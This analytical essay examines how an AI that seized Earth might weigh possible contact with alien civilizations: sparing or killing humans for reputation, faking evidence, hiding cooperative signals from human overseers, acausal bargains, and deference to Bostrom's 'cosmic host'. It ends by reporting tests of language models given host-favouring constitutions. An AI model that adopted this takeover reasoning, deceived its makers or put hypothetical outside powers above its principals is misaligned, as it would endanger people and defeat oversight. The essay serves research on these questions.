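If an AI discounted the future by about 1 part in 42 million a year, having all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe a billion years from now would matter to it only as much as having one galaxy today. An AI that discounted much faster than that would have almost no reason to prepare for contact, even with stakes this large.

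The risk of losing its goals would affect the AI's planning in the same way as impatience. If a branch of the AI has a one in a million chance each year of permanently losing its goals, the chance that they last a billion years is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Preparing on behalf of that branch would then be pointless even for a perfectly patient AI. Preparing is therefore worthwhile only if the AI is almost perfectly patient and expects its goals to remain stable.

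Impatient AIs could still reach a border with another civilization. If an AI discounts the future by one millionth a year, a galaxy that takes 3.3 million years to reach still counts for about 3.7% of its full value, which could be enough to justify sending a ship that needs few resources. Each new colony could make the same calculation, as in the expansion without shared goals that Olson describes. The colonies might eventually reach another civilization even though none of them had a reason to prepare. Even with 69 million years of warning, they would ignore the meeting until the last few million years.

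### Conflict research if one AI wins on Earth

If the AI is patient and its early dispositions last, research into preventing conflict could be useful even if the AI never has a rival on Earth. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) include wars between civilizations among the conflicts such work might prevent. They argue that the work can help only if AIs would sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict, and if alignment (making AI try to do what its overseers want) is either not enough to prevent such conflict or not needed to reduce it. Alignment would not be needed if developers could make an AI less inclined to fight even though they failed to give it the goals they intended.

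*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) makes this argument about spite, which it defines as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite leaves less room for a peaceful deal, as the border example showed.

Macé and colleagues reply to the objection that a superintelligence will have ample time to work out how to bargain for itself. They argue that preferences are likely to last longer than other parts of an AI's behaviour, because agents generally try to preserve what they care about. Greater intelligence would make a spiteful AI better at harming others without giving it a reason to stop. Clifton and colleagues similarly argue that better ways to prove intentions and make binding promises cannot by themselves solve conflicts caused by a preference for conflict. These arguments support research on the AI's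 preferences more than research on bargaining techniques, which the AI could discover later unless it had already committed itself.

Macé and colleagues also describe AIs that cooperate in training because each would respond to a betrayal with severe, permanent punishment. If the threat works, no AI ever carries it out, so training never corrects its harshness. An AI might then carry out the punishment for the first time against an alien neighbour.

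Macé and colleagues suggest that developers score AIs on how well they do rather than whether they beat others, and replace zero-sum games. Developers could also filter spiteful examples out of human data. They would need tests that distinguish spite from useful punishment, because an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit.

A harder objection is that nobody can predict what such changes would do. Developers who cannot give an AI the goals they intend might not be able to control its spite either. Macé and colleagues acknowledge this and consider two ways that training might shape goals. If motives learned early in training later become lasting goals, developers would have to predict which motives a training method produces and which goals those motives become. If the order of training matters little, the result depends on the training objective and on the kinds of goals that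 AI systems learn most easily. A less spiteful objective would then help only if the AI adopted it instead of pretending to.

Reducing spite could also backfire, because rivals might offer worse terms to an AI they considered less vengeful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, since other agents may not know what shaped the AI's preferences or may already have made their own commitments. Both reasons seem stronger for aliens who know nothing about the AI's training. Overall, Macé and colleagues think reducing spite is moderately more likely to do good than harm, but they are not confident it is possible in an AI whose other goals have gone wrong.

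Even a successful change might not benefit anyone humans care about. If neither the AI nor its neighbour values anything humans value, a war between them may destroy little that matters to us. The change would still help if the neighbour had humane values or if a spiteful AI would have caused suffering deliberately. Some of the proposed measures may also take little effort, and developers may be easy to persuade to adopt them. The measures could reduce the risk of war between AIs on Earth as well, so the argument for them does not depend on contact with aliens.

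## Proposals that use future contact to protect humanity

An AI that seizes control of Earth with goals its makers never intended may have no use for people, and its industry could kill them as a side effect by boiling the oceans or taking the sunlight. The prospect of meeting aliens might give it a reason to spare them. One argument is that the AI would keep humans alive to give civilizations it later meets more reason to trust it. Other proposals call on humans to act first, by warning aliens about the AI or promising to judge alien AIs by how they treated their own makers.

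### Why an AI might spare its makers

The argument is that an AI has reason to spare humanity because it cannot rule out alien neighbours. Even SSA with Cook's balanced prior leaves about a 15% chance of them. Because killing everyone is irreversible, sparing people keeps the AI's options open, and it takes few resources. A civilization that meets the AI hundreds of millions of years later may judge it by its record, and refuse to trade or share territory with an AI that wiped out its creators.

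*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually control by well under a billionth. Ord's figures support this. If about three of the 20 billion reachable galaxies become unreachable each year, a one-year delay would reduce the total by about 0.15 billionths.

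Delaying expansion loses the AI more territory if it has neighbours, because they take whatever it is too late to reach. Suppose neighbours 1 billion light-years away on every side start today and everyone expands at 0.8c. Each year the AI delays then moves the border 0.4 light-years closer to Earth and shrinks the AI's territory by about 2.4 billionths. A month's delay would shrink it by only 0.2 billionths.

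An AI would need something in return for sparing humanity, even if doing so took very few of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that leaving Earth its sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Contact with aliens might give the AI a reason to spare humans. If a record of treating them well could prevent wars that would use up a thousandth of the AI's resources, and sparing them would take a billionth, the AI should do so as long as there is at least a one in a million chance that the record would prevent those wars.

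That threshold assumes a patient AI. If the AI discounts the future by one part in 100 million a year, a year's delay loses it that fraction of everything it values, and gains at a border 625 million years away count for only about 0.2% of their full value. The chance would then have to be about one in 200.

Sparing humans might also do more than delay the AI, since survivors might build a second AI or side with the aliens. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that a slight motive to keep humans alive would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing many people might make the AI's victory more certain.

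### What three decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the act it expects to cause the best results. An AI that reasons this way would spare humans if it expected somebody to see what it had done and treat it better as a result. Once it concluded that nobody would, it would have no reason to continue. The argument needs no other decision theory, because the AI's conduct could affect how aliens treat it when they meet at a frontier, just as a shopkeeper's honesty affects his reputation.

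Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. Sparing humans could be good news for an AI, because it might show that the AI is the patient, restrained kind that survives contact. Killing them could also be good news, if it showed that the AI was a ruthless maximizer and such AIs tended to win. Nobody knows how either kind fares, so the theory could favour either choice.

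Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. An AI that wanted to live among trustworthy AIs might spare its makers because similar AIs elsewhere would then spare theirs. This gives an AI a reason to show restraint even towards civilizations that cannot yet see it.

However, the AI benefits directly only when alien AIs treat it well, not when they are kind to their own makers. The AIs could all follow a rule of cooperating with one another while killing their creators. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares describes how an AI might do this by hiding something in its mind that humans would overlook but another superintelligence would recognise. The AI could then betray the humans and still prove to other superintelligences that it will cooperate with them. Soares argues more generally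 that such agents cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want.

### What a cheap act proves

Suppose the aliens initially think that half of all AIs are trustworthy, and that 90% of trustworthy AIs spare their makers. How much they learn from whether the AI spared humanity depends on what share of untrustworthy AIs would also spare their makers.

| | Untrustworthy AIs that spare their makers | Aliens' trust if the AI spared humans | Aliens' trust if it killed them |
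|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing is cheap | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Sparing is expensive | 10% | 90% | 10% |

If sparing humans takes few resources, nearly every AI that cares about its reputation will do it, so the act earns very little trust. Killing humans would still lose the AI a good deal of trust, which is a better reason to spare them. The AI could send a stronger signal by treating humans far more generously than it needed to, but protecting its reputation would then take more than a billionth of its resources.

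The table also assumes that aliens care how an AI treated its makers. A commenter on *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, writing as an unfriendly AI, asks why other unfriendly AIs would trust it less because of what it did to humans. An alien AI that had killed its own creators might see nothing wrong with it. Other AIs might care only slightly, if humans matter to them about as much as whales or honey bees matter to states. Australia has objected to Japanese whaling, but states rarely decide whether to trust each other based on how they treat animals.

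Proponents reply that the AI cannot know in advance which kind of neighbour it will meet. A neighbour loyal to its own makers might punish an AI that killed humanity, so sparing humans reduces that risk. The AI may also refuse to let strangers inspect its mind, since this could expose its weaknesses, but it can still point to its surviving makers as evidence that it can be trusted.

### Evidence from 500 million light-years away

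That reply works only if the aliens can tell whether the makers have survived. In the example at 0.8c, aliens at the border see Earth as it was 500 million years earlier. If the AI killed everyone just before the frontiers met, the aliens would see no sign of it for another 500 million years.

Alien observers would not see much in any case. The formula for the spread of a laser beam also gives the sharpness of a telescope, and by that formula they would need an instrument about 39,000 kilometres wide just to separate Earth's infrared light from the Sun's. They might then detect oxygen in the atmosphere, but they could not tell whether anyone on Earth was free or happy. Because the AI would control the Solar System, it could also alter the light that reached them.

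Closer evidence would have to come from the AI itself. Its ships could carry recordings, or even living people, to the border. But it might have altered those people's brains to make them praise it, or it could invent a history in which its makers survived and were a species these aliens would like more than humans. If faking the evidence takes fewer resources than keeping humanity alive, the AI has a reason to kill everyone and fake the evidence. Aliens who expect this will ignore the evidence, and then the AI gains nothing by sparing humans or pretending to.

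Advocates of the argument admit that verification is one of its weaker points and that they have no strong answer. Their best reply is that an AI that had kept its makers alive would want to prove it, so it might welcome outside observers and build lasting records. Distance makes this difficult too, because an inspector who left the border at nearly the speed of light would take 500 million years to reach Earth, and the report would take another 500 million to come back.

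### What the survivors might get

An AI that wanted a good record of treating humans would have reason to do only the minimum that aliens would accept. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that preserving Earth's environment takes more resources than keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boil. Keeping people only as computer emulations of their brains would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. A counter-appeal to *An appeal to AI superintelligence* accepts some of the reasons for preserving humans but denies that they require preserving anything like the present number.

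The AI might not keep anyone alive in the ordinary sense. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI that valued its own history might store human brains or a digital record of how people's atoms were arranged. Living survivors could spend millions of years with no political power and barely enough to live on. People who prioritize preventing suffering might consider that worse than a quick extinction. Advocates of the signalling argument accept that such survival would be a poor outcome by most human standards. They claim only that it might be less bad than extinction and might leave humans some chance of improving their position later.

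### Warning other civilizations

Humans could try to strengthen the AI's reasons for restraint before it takes over. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, offers the AI practical reasons not to exterminate humanity. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes writing to the aliens instead. People would use existing transmitters, such as the Deep Space Network's, to announce that humans may soon lose control of an AI. The message would advise listeners not to run any program or build any machine from instructions sent from Earth until they had verified who was in charge there.

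The proposal rests on the idea that the AI could spread faster by radio than by ship. It might send a design that tricked a distant civilization into building a copy of it. If the warning prevented this, the AI would have to send ships. A signal covers a distance d, in light-years, in d years, while ships at a fraction v of the speed of light take d/v years. A civilization that stayed at home would therefore have

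d × (1/v − 1)

years between the warning and the ships. Ships travelling at 0.9c would give the inhabitants of Andromeda about 280,000 years to prepare, as much warning as they would get of Wiblin's projectile.

A warning to alien civilizations would not get further ahead of the AI's own signals as it travels, because both move at the speed of light. If people send it ten years before the AI takes over, it arrives ten years before the AI's first message, however far away the listeners are. They would have to understand it within those ten years. If the AI sent ships, its visible expansion would already alert anyone watching. The warning would add an explanation of what they were seeing, and it would matter most if the AI hid its expansion.

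*Warning Aliens* expects the message to influence the AI on Earth as well. The message would slow the AI's spread and so make a takeover less rewarding, which might lead the AI to accept less risk in attempting one. This effect is probably small, because the AI can trick aliens by radio only where somebody is listening, and it would need ships to reach every empty galaxy anyway.

The message's senders would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well, and would promise to do the same for any AI the aliens made. An AI from Earth would probably encounter this promise in its training data. Even if no alien ever received the message, the AI could not quickly be sure of that, because it would have to wait 5 million years for a reply from Andromeda. This delay is one reason *Warning Aliens* recommends distant targets over nearby stars. The promise is the more promising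 part of the plan because it could work without a successful transmission, as long as the AI was uncertain whether aliens had received it.

### A promise to fight

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes a harsher promise. Humans would send out what they know about alignment and announce how their own AI, if they managed to align it, would treat the AIs it met. It would fight any AI that was not aligned with its makers, and any aligned AI whose makers had heard the promise and declined to make it. It would share the universe with those who had made the promise. Fighting could mean war or creating whatever the other AI most wanted to avoid.

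The plan is meant to protect humans if their own AI is misaligned. If enough alien civilizations adopted the rule, that AI would expect to meet powerful enemies, and it might change its goals to give humans a share of its resources rather than face those enemies. The proposal assumes that an AI's resources grow as the cube of its age and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. If the AI from Earth is 600 million years old when it meets an alien AI half that age, it has eight times the resources and an 8/9 chance of winning. To avoid a war in which the loser forfeits everything, it should be willing to give up as much as a ninth of what it has, which would be an enormous amount for humanity.

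That figure depends on wars of conquest being feasible. If defenders have the advantage in wars between galaxies, as Wiblin argues, the aliens could refuse to share the border but could not destroy the AI, so the AI would concede much less. But even a small concession might keep humans alive.

The punishments also create problems. Soares argues that an AI using a theory like functional decision theory would ignore threats, because an agent that gives in to them attracts more. A harsh rule could also start wars between civilizations that had each succeeded in aligning their AI. They might define "aligned with its makers" differently, like Kokotajlo's two AIs that disagreed about bullying, or one might have thought the promise barbaric. The softer rule in *Warning Aliens* is safer because it can work by giving better terms to AIs with a good record, without obliging anyone to fight.

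### Why the messages may fail

*Mitigating the damage* estimates that Earth's radio signals stay legible for a few hundred light-years with current technology. Andromeda is about 8,000 times farther away than 300 light-years, so the same signal would be about 70 million times weaker there. Supporters reply that people could aim a narrow beam and that advanced civilizations would have much larger receivers. When a commenter on *Warning Aliens* asked how large a receiver in Andromeda would need to be, nobody gave a figure. *Mitigating the damage* concedes that humans might need an aligned AI before they could send the message it proposes, and by then they would no longer need the protection.

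The warning is also less likely to be useful if detecting it requires a larger receiver, because a civilization able to build one has probably already made its own AI or is itself an AI. The civilizations that would benefit most have radio but no advanced AI, and for humans that stage may last only a couple of centuries. A message sent to another galaxy is very unlikely to arrive during that stage. The main argument for sending it anyway is that doing so takes few resources and could save entire civilizations, so even a tiny chance of success might justify it.

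Aliens who received the message might not understand it. Both proposals mention CosmicOS, an artificial language meant to be understandable to anyone who knows physics and computing, but participants in the *Warning Aliens* discussion knew of no test in which outsiders had deciphered it. One participant suggested starting with simple two-dimensional pictures. Pictures might show a planet and a radio dish, but it would be much harder to convey the ideas the promise depends on, such as treating one's creators well.

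Even if aliens understood the message, they would have to decide whether to believe it, since an AI could send false promises as easily as humans could send sincere ones. A warning might also do harm by giving aliens the idea of building an advanced AI. Some people fear that a warning would reveal Earth to hostile listeners, although *Warning Aliens* answers that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years.

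The most troubling drawback would arise if humans succeeded in aligning their AI. Aliens who had taken the warning seriously would distrust every later signal from Earth, because they could not tell an aligned AI's reassurances from a malicious AI's lies. The aligned AI's ships might then arrive at a border that the aliens had spent hundreds of millions of years fortifying against them. *Warning Aliens* acknowledges this loss of credibility, but argues that aliens could also interpret silence as selfish concealment.

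### Who would pay to save humans

Aliens could also offer the AI something in exchange for sparing humans. Soares argues that their influence over an AI that wants paperclips depends on how many paperclips they will offer. To persuade it to leave humans half of the territory it could reach, they would have to offer more than that half is worth to it, and he doubts that all the friendly aliens it might meet would offer so much. Persuading it to leave humans a single star system would take far less, but the AI could make a great many paperclips from that too, and aliens would have many other uses for their wealth.

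Soares allows for one kind of rescue, in which the AI scans human brains before killing people and later sells the scans to an alien civilization that wants them. Compassionate aliens might then run the scans and give humans a small part of their territory to live in. He regards this as charity from strangers after humanity has lost everything else, not as a deal between humans and the AI.

The possibility of such a sale weakens the argument from irreversibility. Stored scans would preserve much of what aliens might value in humans, and they could not rebel or build a second AI. An AI that wanted to keep its options open could therefore store scans instead of keeping people alive. It might still have to leave people alive for a while, since scanning billions of brains may strain a young AI's resources.

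*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is more hopeful, because if saving humans takes so few resources, only a tiny fraction of powerful beings would need to care about them. It estimates that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have a 25% chance of causing extinction. But these estimates combine compensation from aliens with other motives for sparing people, including the AI's own preferences, so they don't give a separate probability that aliens would save anyone.

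### Payers the AI will never meet

In some proposals, the parties that would reward the AI never come near its frontier. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, imagines that humans align their AI and settle a large part of the universe. They then simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. Whenever a simulated AI takes over but leaves its humans alone, the simulators give it ten real planets.

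An AI that has just taken over the real Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it loses one planet if it is in the real world and gains ten if it is in a simulation. It should therefore spare them if it puts the chance of being in such a simulation above 1 in 11. Matolcsi would require the AI to commit to this policy before it became intelligent enough to tell whether it was in a simulation.

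Soares objects that simulators might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well. He also argues that humans may succeed in too few worlds to provide the resources needed to save the others. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses, the survivors could hardly offer enough to secure one star for those who failed. He adds that the survivors might not know what the AI wanted, or might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi replies that success is far more likely than that, that the simulators could see what each simulated AI wanted, and that a few willing people could provide enough resources.

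A participant in the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* argues that this kind of trade can work even under causal decision theory, because an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation has an ordinary reason to please whoever runs the simulation. But that AI would have to act on a guess about payers it could not examine, whereas an AI selling scans at a border could inspect the buyer and the payment first. Soares recommends that people who hope for rescue by trade discuss buyers at the border, because reasoning about more distant buyers adds a step where they can easily fool themselves. He says that in either case they would still have to ask whether the aliens are likely to be kind.

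## Bostrom's cosmic host and contact with older powers

The neighbours in the border model were roughly the AI's equals. But some civilizations could be far older than any AI from Earth, and an AI that met one would have to bargain from a weaker position. It might even find that it was already living in another power's territory.

### How unequal a meeting could be

We see no expanding civilizations in the sky, which limits how much of a head start an openly expanding neighbour can have. Suppose a civilization 1 billion light-years away expands at 0.8c. If it had started more than a billion years ago, its light would already have reached Earth. If it started just under a billion years ago and the AI sets out today at the same speed, their frontiers meet after about 125 million years. The older civilization's territory then has a radius of 900 million light-years and the AI's 100 million,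 so the older one holds about 729 times as much space.

The distance between them makes no difference to this limit. If both expand at a fraction v of the speed of light, the older side's radius can be at most

(1 + v) / (1 − v)

times the AI's when they meet. At half the speed of light the ratio is 3, which gives the older side 27 times as much space.

The limit applies only to civilizations that astronomers would recognise. A civilization that hides could be billions of years older and have reached the Solar System before humans evolved.

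### Rulers that stay hidden

Vinding (2024), in *Silent cosmic rulers*, describes civilizations that expand as widely as grabby ones but leave the space they hold looking natural. They let life evolve there and step in only to stop a new civilization from becoming a rival. If Earth lies in such a territory, the AI will probably meet one overwhelming power around the time it becomes strong enough to worry that power, rather than hundreds of millions of years later.

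Vinding suggests that a civilization might stay quiet because spreading its activity thinly could help it avoid internal conflict, or because it is hiding from possible enemies. It might also want to learn from young civilizations, a motive that *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?* (Vinding 2023) had already proposed. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, proposed instead that selection on a cosmic scale may wipe out species that advertise themselves. The survivors would then be quiet even if none of them ruled anyone.

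One objection is that a single rebellious faction could start building on a visible scale and end the silence. Vinding replies that a large majority could hunt down a small breakaway group, and that the earliest civilization in a region a billion light-years across could impose silence on everyone who came later. Another objection is that leaving most starlight uncollected gives a civilization less energy for expansion, so grabby civilizations might outrun it. He answers that ships at the frontier may not need that energy, and that it would be hard for resources collected far behind them to catch up anyway.

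His picture conflicts with the grabby model, whose estimates of expansion speeds and starting dates both fail if Earth is already inside another civilization's territory. But silent rulers do not obviously explain why humans appeared so early, since they allow new civilizations to arise. Vinding replies that humans may not be early, or that the rulers may stop new life from evolving once they meet a hostile rival and no longer benefit from hiding.

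Anthropic reasoning gives his idea some support. In Olson's formula, if an average of three grabby civilizations could have reached a given point by now, only about 5% of space (e⁻³) is still empty. If all of them were silent rulers instead, civilizations like ours could arise everywhere and there would be about 20 times as many, so SIA would favour the silent universe by about 20 to 1. SSA can also favour living under silent rulers in a mixed universe. If silent rulers held 60% of space, grabby civilizations held 35% and nobody held the rest, about 92% of civilizations like ours would live under silent rulers. Both calculations assume that the rulers let civilizations arise at the natural rate, and neither gives the prior probability that such rulers exist. Vinding claims only that people should not round the probability of something like this down to zero.

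An AI's expansion would test this idea. Rulers who suppress rivals would have to act before the AI controlled much of the galaxy. The AI could do that in as little as 200,000 years at half the speed of light. If nobody had interfered by then, it would have good evidence that nobody governed the Milky Way.

On AI safety, Vinding concludes that developers should consider how their systems might affect other civilizations, as well as whether humans survive. Values fixed in an early AI could shape encounters with those civilizations for a very long time, and even a slight influence on a power that controls many galaxies could matter a great deal. But nobody knows whether a given change to an AI would make its effect on an unknown power better or worse. Vinding replies that the reasons on each side would rarely balance exactly, so further research should help, which may be true but gives developers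 no guidance yet on what to build.

### Bostrom's argument for a cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft in outline form, considers a much wider range of older powers. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever agent or group of agents has the dominant preferences and agreements at the scale of everything that exists. Its members could be civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which humans live.

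Bostrom thinks a cosmic host probably exists, because one could arise in several ways. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some physical theories imply a vast number of other universes. If humans live in a simulation, somebody must be running it. Humans may also create superintelligences that later become part of a host. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes a host more likely still, though many philosophers reject it.

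Few of these possibilities would lead to a meeting at a frontier. Nearly all the civilizations in an infinite universe are too far away to meet, and other universes are out of reach. Bostrom calls it "very far from certain" that the observable universe contains extraterrestrial civilizations, and "arguably not even likely". The region that matters for contact may be smaller than the observable universe. Ord's limit of 33 billion light-years for civilizations starting now encloses only about 36% of its volume, although older civilizations could come from farther away. One can therefore agree with Bostrom that a host probably exists and still doubt that an AI from Earth will meet one of its members.

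Bostrom next suggests that the host may care about places it does not control. It might be unable to reach Earth, or it might choose not to intervene. He compares the second case to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would not use a drug to guarantee it. The host could care about the inhabitants of such a place for their own sake. A member of the host could also care because it expects another member to respond to what the inhabitants do.

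The host could influence these places without reaching them by making its behaviour at home depend on what it predicts distant agents will do. Agents who cared about what happened in the host's territory would then have a reason to act as it wished. Agents beyond the host's reach may also come within its reach later, for example through physical contact with a more advanced civilization.

Members of the host that can reach one another could then develop norms through repeated dealings, as people and states do. Members that never meet could do so by modelling one another's choices and adjusting their own. Bostrom adds that advanced societies might come to share values, because they would all have AI advisers and the technology to redesign themselves. Even two members at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

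Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that the host's members may treat the AI, or things it cares about, better or worse depending on its conduct. He illustrates the moral reason with a traveller sharing a sleeping compartment on a train, who has some reason to leave the window open if everyone else has asked for that, even if nobody could stop him from closing it. Cosmic norms might also be part of what morality is. Or, if there are independent moral truths, much older minds probably know more of them than humans do. He concludes that people should aim to build an AI that becomes a good cosmic citizen, one that is cooperative, modest and respectful of the host's norms.

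None of these steps strictly requires physical contact, but contact changes how several of them work.

| Step in the argument | What physical contact adds |
|---|---|
| A host exists | Nothing, since all its members could be out of reach |
| The host influences places it does not control | Messages, trade and force, where otherwise it must rely on predictions |
| Norms form among its members | Repeated dealings and direct enforcement |
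| The AI has a prudential reason to comply | A neighbour that can reward or punish it |
| The AI has a moral reason to comply | Nothing essential |
| The AI learns what the norms are | Direct evidence, where otherwise it must work them out by reasoning |

A good cosmic citizen could still use some of its resources as it pleased, but the cosmic order would decide how much influence it had. Bostrom lists possible voting rules, including one vote per civilization, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for those that came first. The choice would matter a lot to a latecomer. In the example at 0.8c, one vote per civilization would give the AI half the votes in a dispute with its neighbour, while votes in proportion to territory would give it about 0.14%. Bostrom warns against insisting on whichever rule seems fairest to us.

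He also argues that the host may want humans to build superintelligence, because a superintelligence could discover cosmic norms and act on them far better than humans can. The host might therefore dislike delays that raise the chance that nobody ever builds one. It could still welcome a pause to solve alignment if the resulting AI would be easier to live with. Bostrom thinks an AI with human values may be, because those values are easy to satisfy. Most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies, while a misaligned AI might want everything it could get.

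The host's interests could also conflict with humanity's. If failed alignment nearly always produced AIs with the same goal, and most of the host's members were such AIs, they might prefer alignment to fail on Earth too. As an extreme case, Bostrom describes an AI that would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist. Humans who relied on that AI for protection would then lose it because of the AI's judgement about beings those humans had never met.

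### Bargaining from weakness

Fearon's model shows how little a much weaker side can demand. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating an older power in a war over a cluster of galaxies, and the war would cost the older power only 0.1% of the cluster's value. If fighting would cost the AI more than its 1% chance is worth, it should accept any share at all. The older power will concede at most

0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011

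or 1.1% of the cluster. The AI could get more by making itself expensive to attack. If mobile habitats and hidden weapons raised the older power's losses to 10% of the cluster's value, the most it would concede would rise to 11%. But an older power might mistake those preparations for an attack.

Norms could help the AI even if it didn't build up its arms. If other civilizations would punish the older power for seizing the whole cluster, and the punishment would set it back by the equivalent of 20% of the cluster, it would concede up to 21.1% even to an AI with few defences. This requires other civilizations that are close and strong enough to punish the older power, and that care enough to do so. Without them, the supposed norms may be no more than whatever the strongest side wants. The AI would then have a prudential reason to obey, but Bostrom's moral reasons would be much weaker.

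A young AI's growth could also provoke an attack, as in the earlier example of a shift in power. An older power would have little reason to trust a promise alone to stay small, so the AI might have to accept inspections that an equal could refuse, or live under supervision within a fixed territory. Deference would protect the AI only if the older power preferred a supervised neighbour to having no neighbour.

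Reputation would also work differently, because an older power that had met many young AIs could compare this one with the others. It might count sparing humanity in the AI's favour. Observers already hidden in the Solar System could see how the AI treated people as it happened, rather than 500 million years late like the aliens at the border in the earlier example, and the AI would find it much harder to fake the evidence. However, observers who had watched centuries of human wars and famines without helping might not care much about human welfare. Or they might have a strict rule against interfering, in which case they might not stop the AI from harming people either.

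Bostrom adds that the host may judge how an AI reaches a decision as well as the decision itself, and remarks that "game theory may be morally suspect." This also matters in practice, because if an AI obeys only out of calculated self-interest, an older power that can read its mind will expect it to rebel when the calculation changes. Macé and colleagues' argument for shaping an AI's preferences early therefore applies here too, since a cooperative disposition may help a weak AI more than skill at bargaining.

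Too much deference to the host would make the AI easy to deceive. An ordinary neighbouring civilization could claim to speak for the host and order the AI to give up its territory. The AI could not quickly check with other civilizations, because their replies might take hundreds of millions of years. The AI would be safer treating such a claim as a bargaining tactic until it had independent evidence.

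### Doubts about alien minds

Bostrom's argument requires some advanced civilizations to be rational, able to coordinate over great distances, and consistent in what they want for places far from home. Their preferences must also give others a reason to comply, and an AI must be able to discover what those preferences are. Each of these five assumptions depends on the ones before it. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

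Many powerful civilizations might not want to influence anyone. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have suggested that some could sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. These civilizations might guard their resources against intruders but make no treaties. The futurist John Smart has proposed that advanced civilizations turn inward and consider it wrong to contact younger ones, because messages would make the younger civilizations all develop in the same way. If only a few powerful civilizations belong to the host, it is hard to see why their preferences should be norms for everyone else.

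Aliens may also not reason as humans do. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that human-like intelligence is a recent product of one evolutionary path and that evolution does not generally converge on it. Dolphins and octopuses handle their environments well without building radio telescopes. An alien species could likewise survive very well with no concept of moral obligation. This doubt matters less for aliens an AI would meet at a frontier, because a civilization must pursue its goals fairly consistently to hold galaxies for hundreds of millions of years. That consistency might be enough for bargaining, but it gives little reason to expect shared moral values.

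Advanced minds also may not come to want similar things. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found weaker common tendencies than Bostrom's earlier work on AI suggests. Civilizations might still develop similar institutions if they all relied on AI advisers they could inspect and correct. But advisers built under very different conditions could give very different advice.

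Neighbours in physical contact need much less agreement, because they can divide a galaxy cluster without sharing any values. Their rules would probably cover only what each could verify at the border, such as where the other's ships were. A rule about how to treat people 500 million light-years behind the border would be much harder to enforce. Contact could therefore plausibly lead to rules about territory, but it is much less likely to lead to the broader moral order that Bostrom has in mind.

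Bostrom's draft also says little about what cosmic norms would require. Plausible candidates include preventing extreme suffering and avoiding irreversible changes. An AI could not confirm these by reasoning alone, because whether other civilizations exist is an empirical question. If none exist yet, the AI's own values might become the first norms that later civilizations encounter.

### How language models respond to the idea

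*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* (2026) reports experiments on whether written instructions can make current language models favour a cosmic host. Language models played six delegates with different ethical views, one of whom represented the host, and amended a 37-clause set of principles for an AI. Another model combined the amendments into a "constitution" that put the probability that the host exists at either 10% or 90%. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, instead describes the percentage as the host delegate's voting weight, so it is not entirely clear what the experiments varied.

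The tested models then read one of these constitutions and answered 30 moral dilemmas based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each dilemma, they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's norms. Most tests used three runs per model.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms in 18% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus models in 3–7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 in 0–11%. The 10% constitution lowered Gemini's figure to about 3%. The 90% constitution raised it to 35%, but even then Gemini ranked the host's norms last in 53% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 moved by only 3 percentage points, or about one dilemma in 30. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 18 points away from human welfare, but mostly towards reducing suffering.

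In one dilemma, the 90% constitution made several models less willing to follow the host. The constitution put preventing severe harm ahead of cooperation, and the option that served the host would have let trillions of simulated beings suffer.

Another version of the constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare. It told models to choose policies as if many similar agents would choose the same ones. For three models this had a larger effect than the constitution about the host:

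| Model | Change with the 90% host constitution | Change with the policy constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |

This could mean that the models were following the reasoning about cooperation and not just reacting to talk of aliens. But the policy constitution also left out the instruction to put preventing suffering first, which could explain some of the difference. A separate test used questions in which an agent's choice is evidence about what others have predicted or chosen. With the 90% host constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's preference for evidential over causal decision theory rose by 29 points, which supports the view that it was following the reasoning. OLMo 3.1 Instruct moved the other way, so its answers to the dilemmas may reflect little understanding of the argument.

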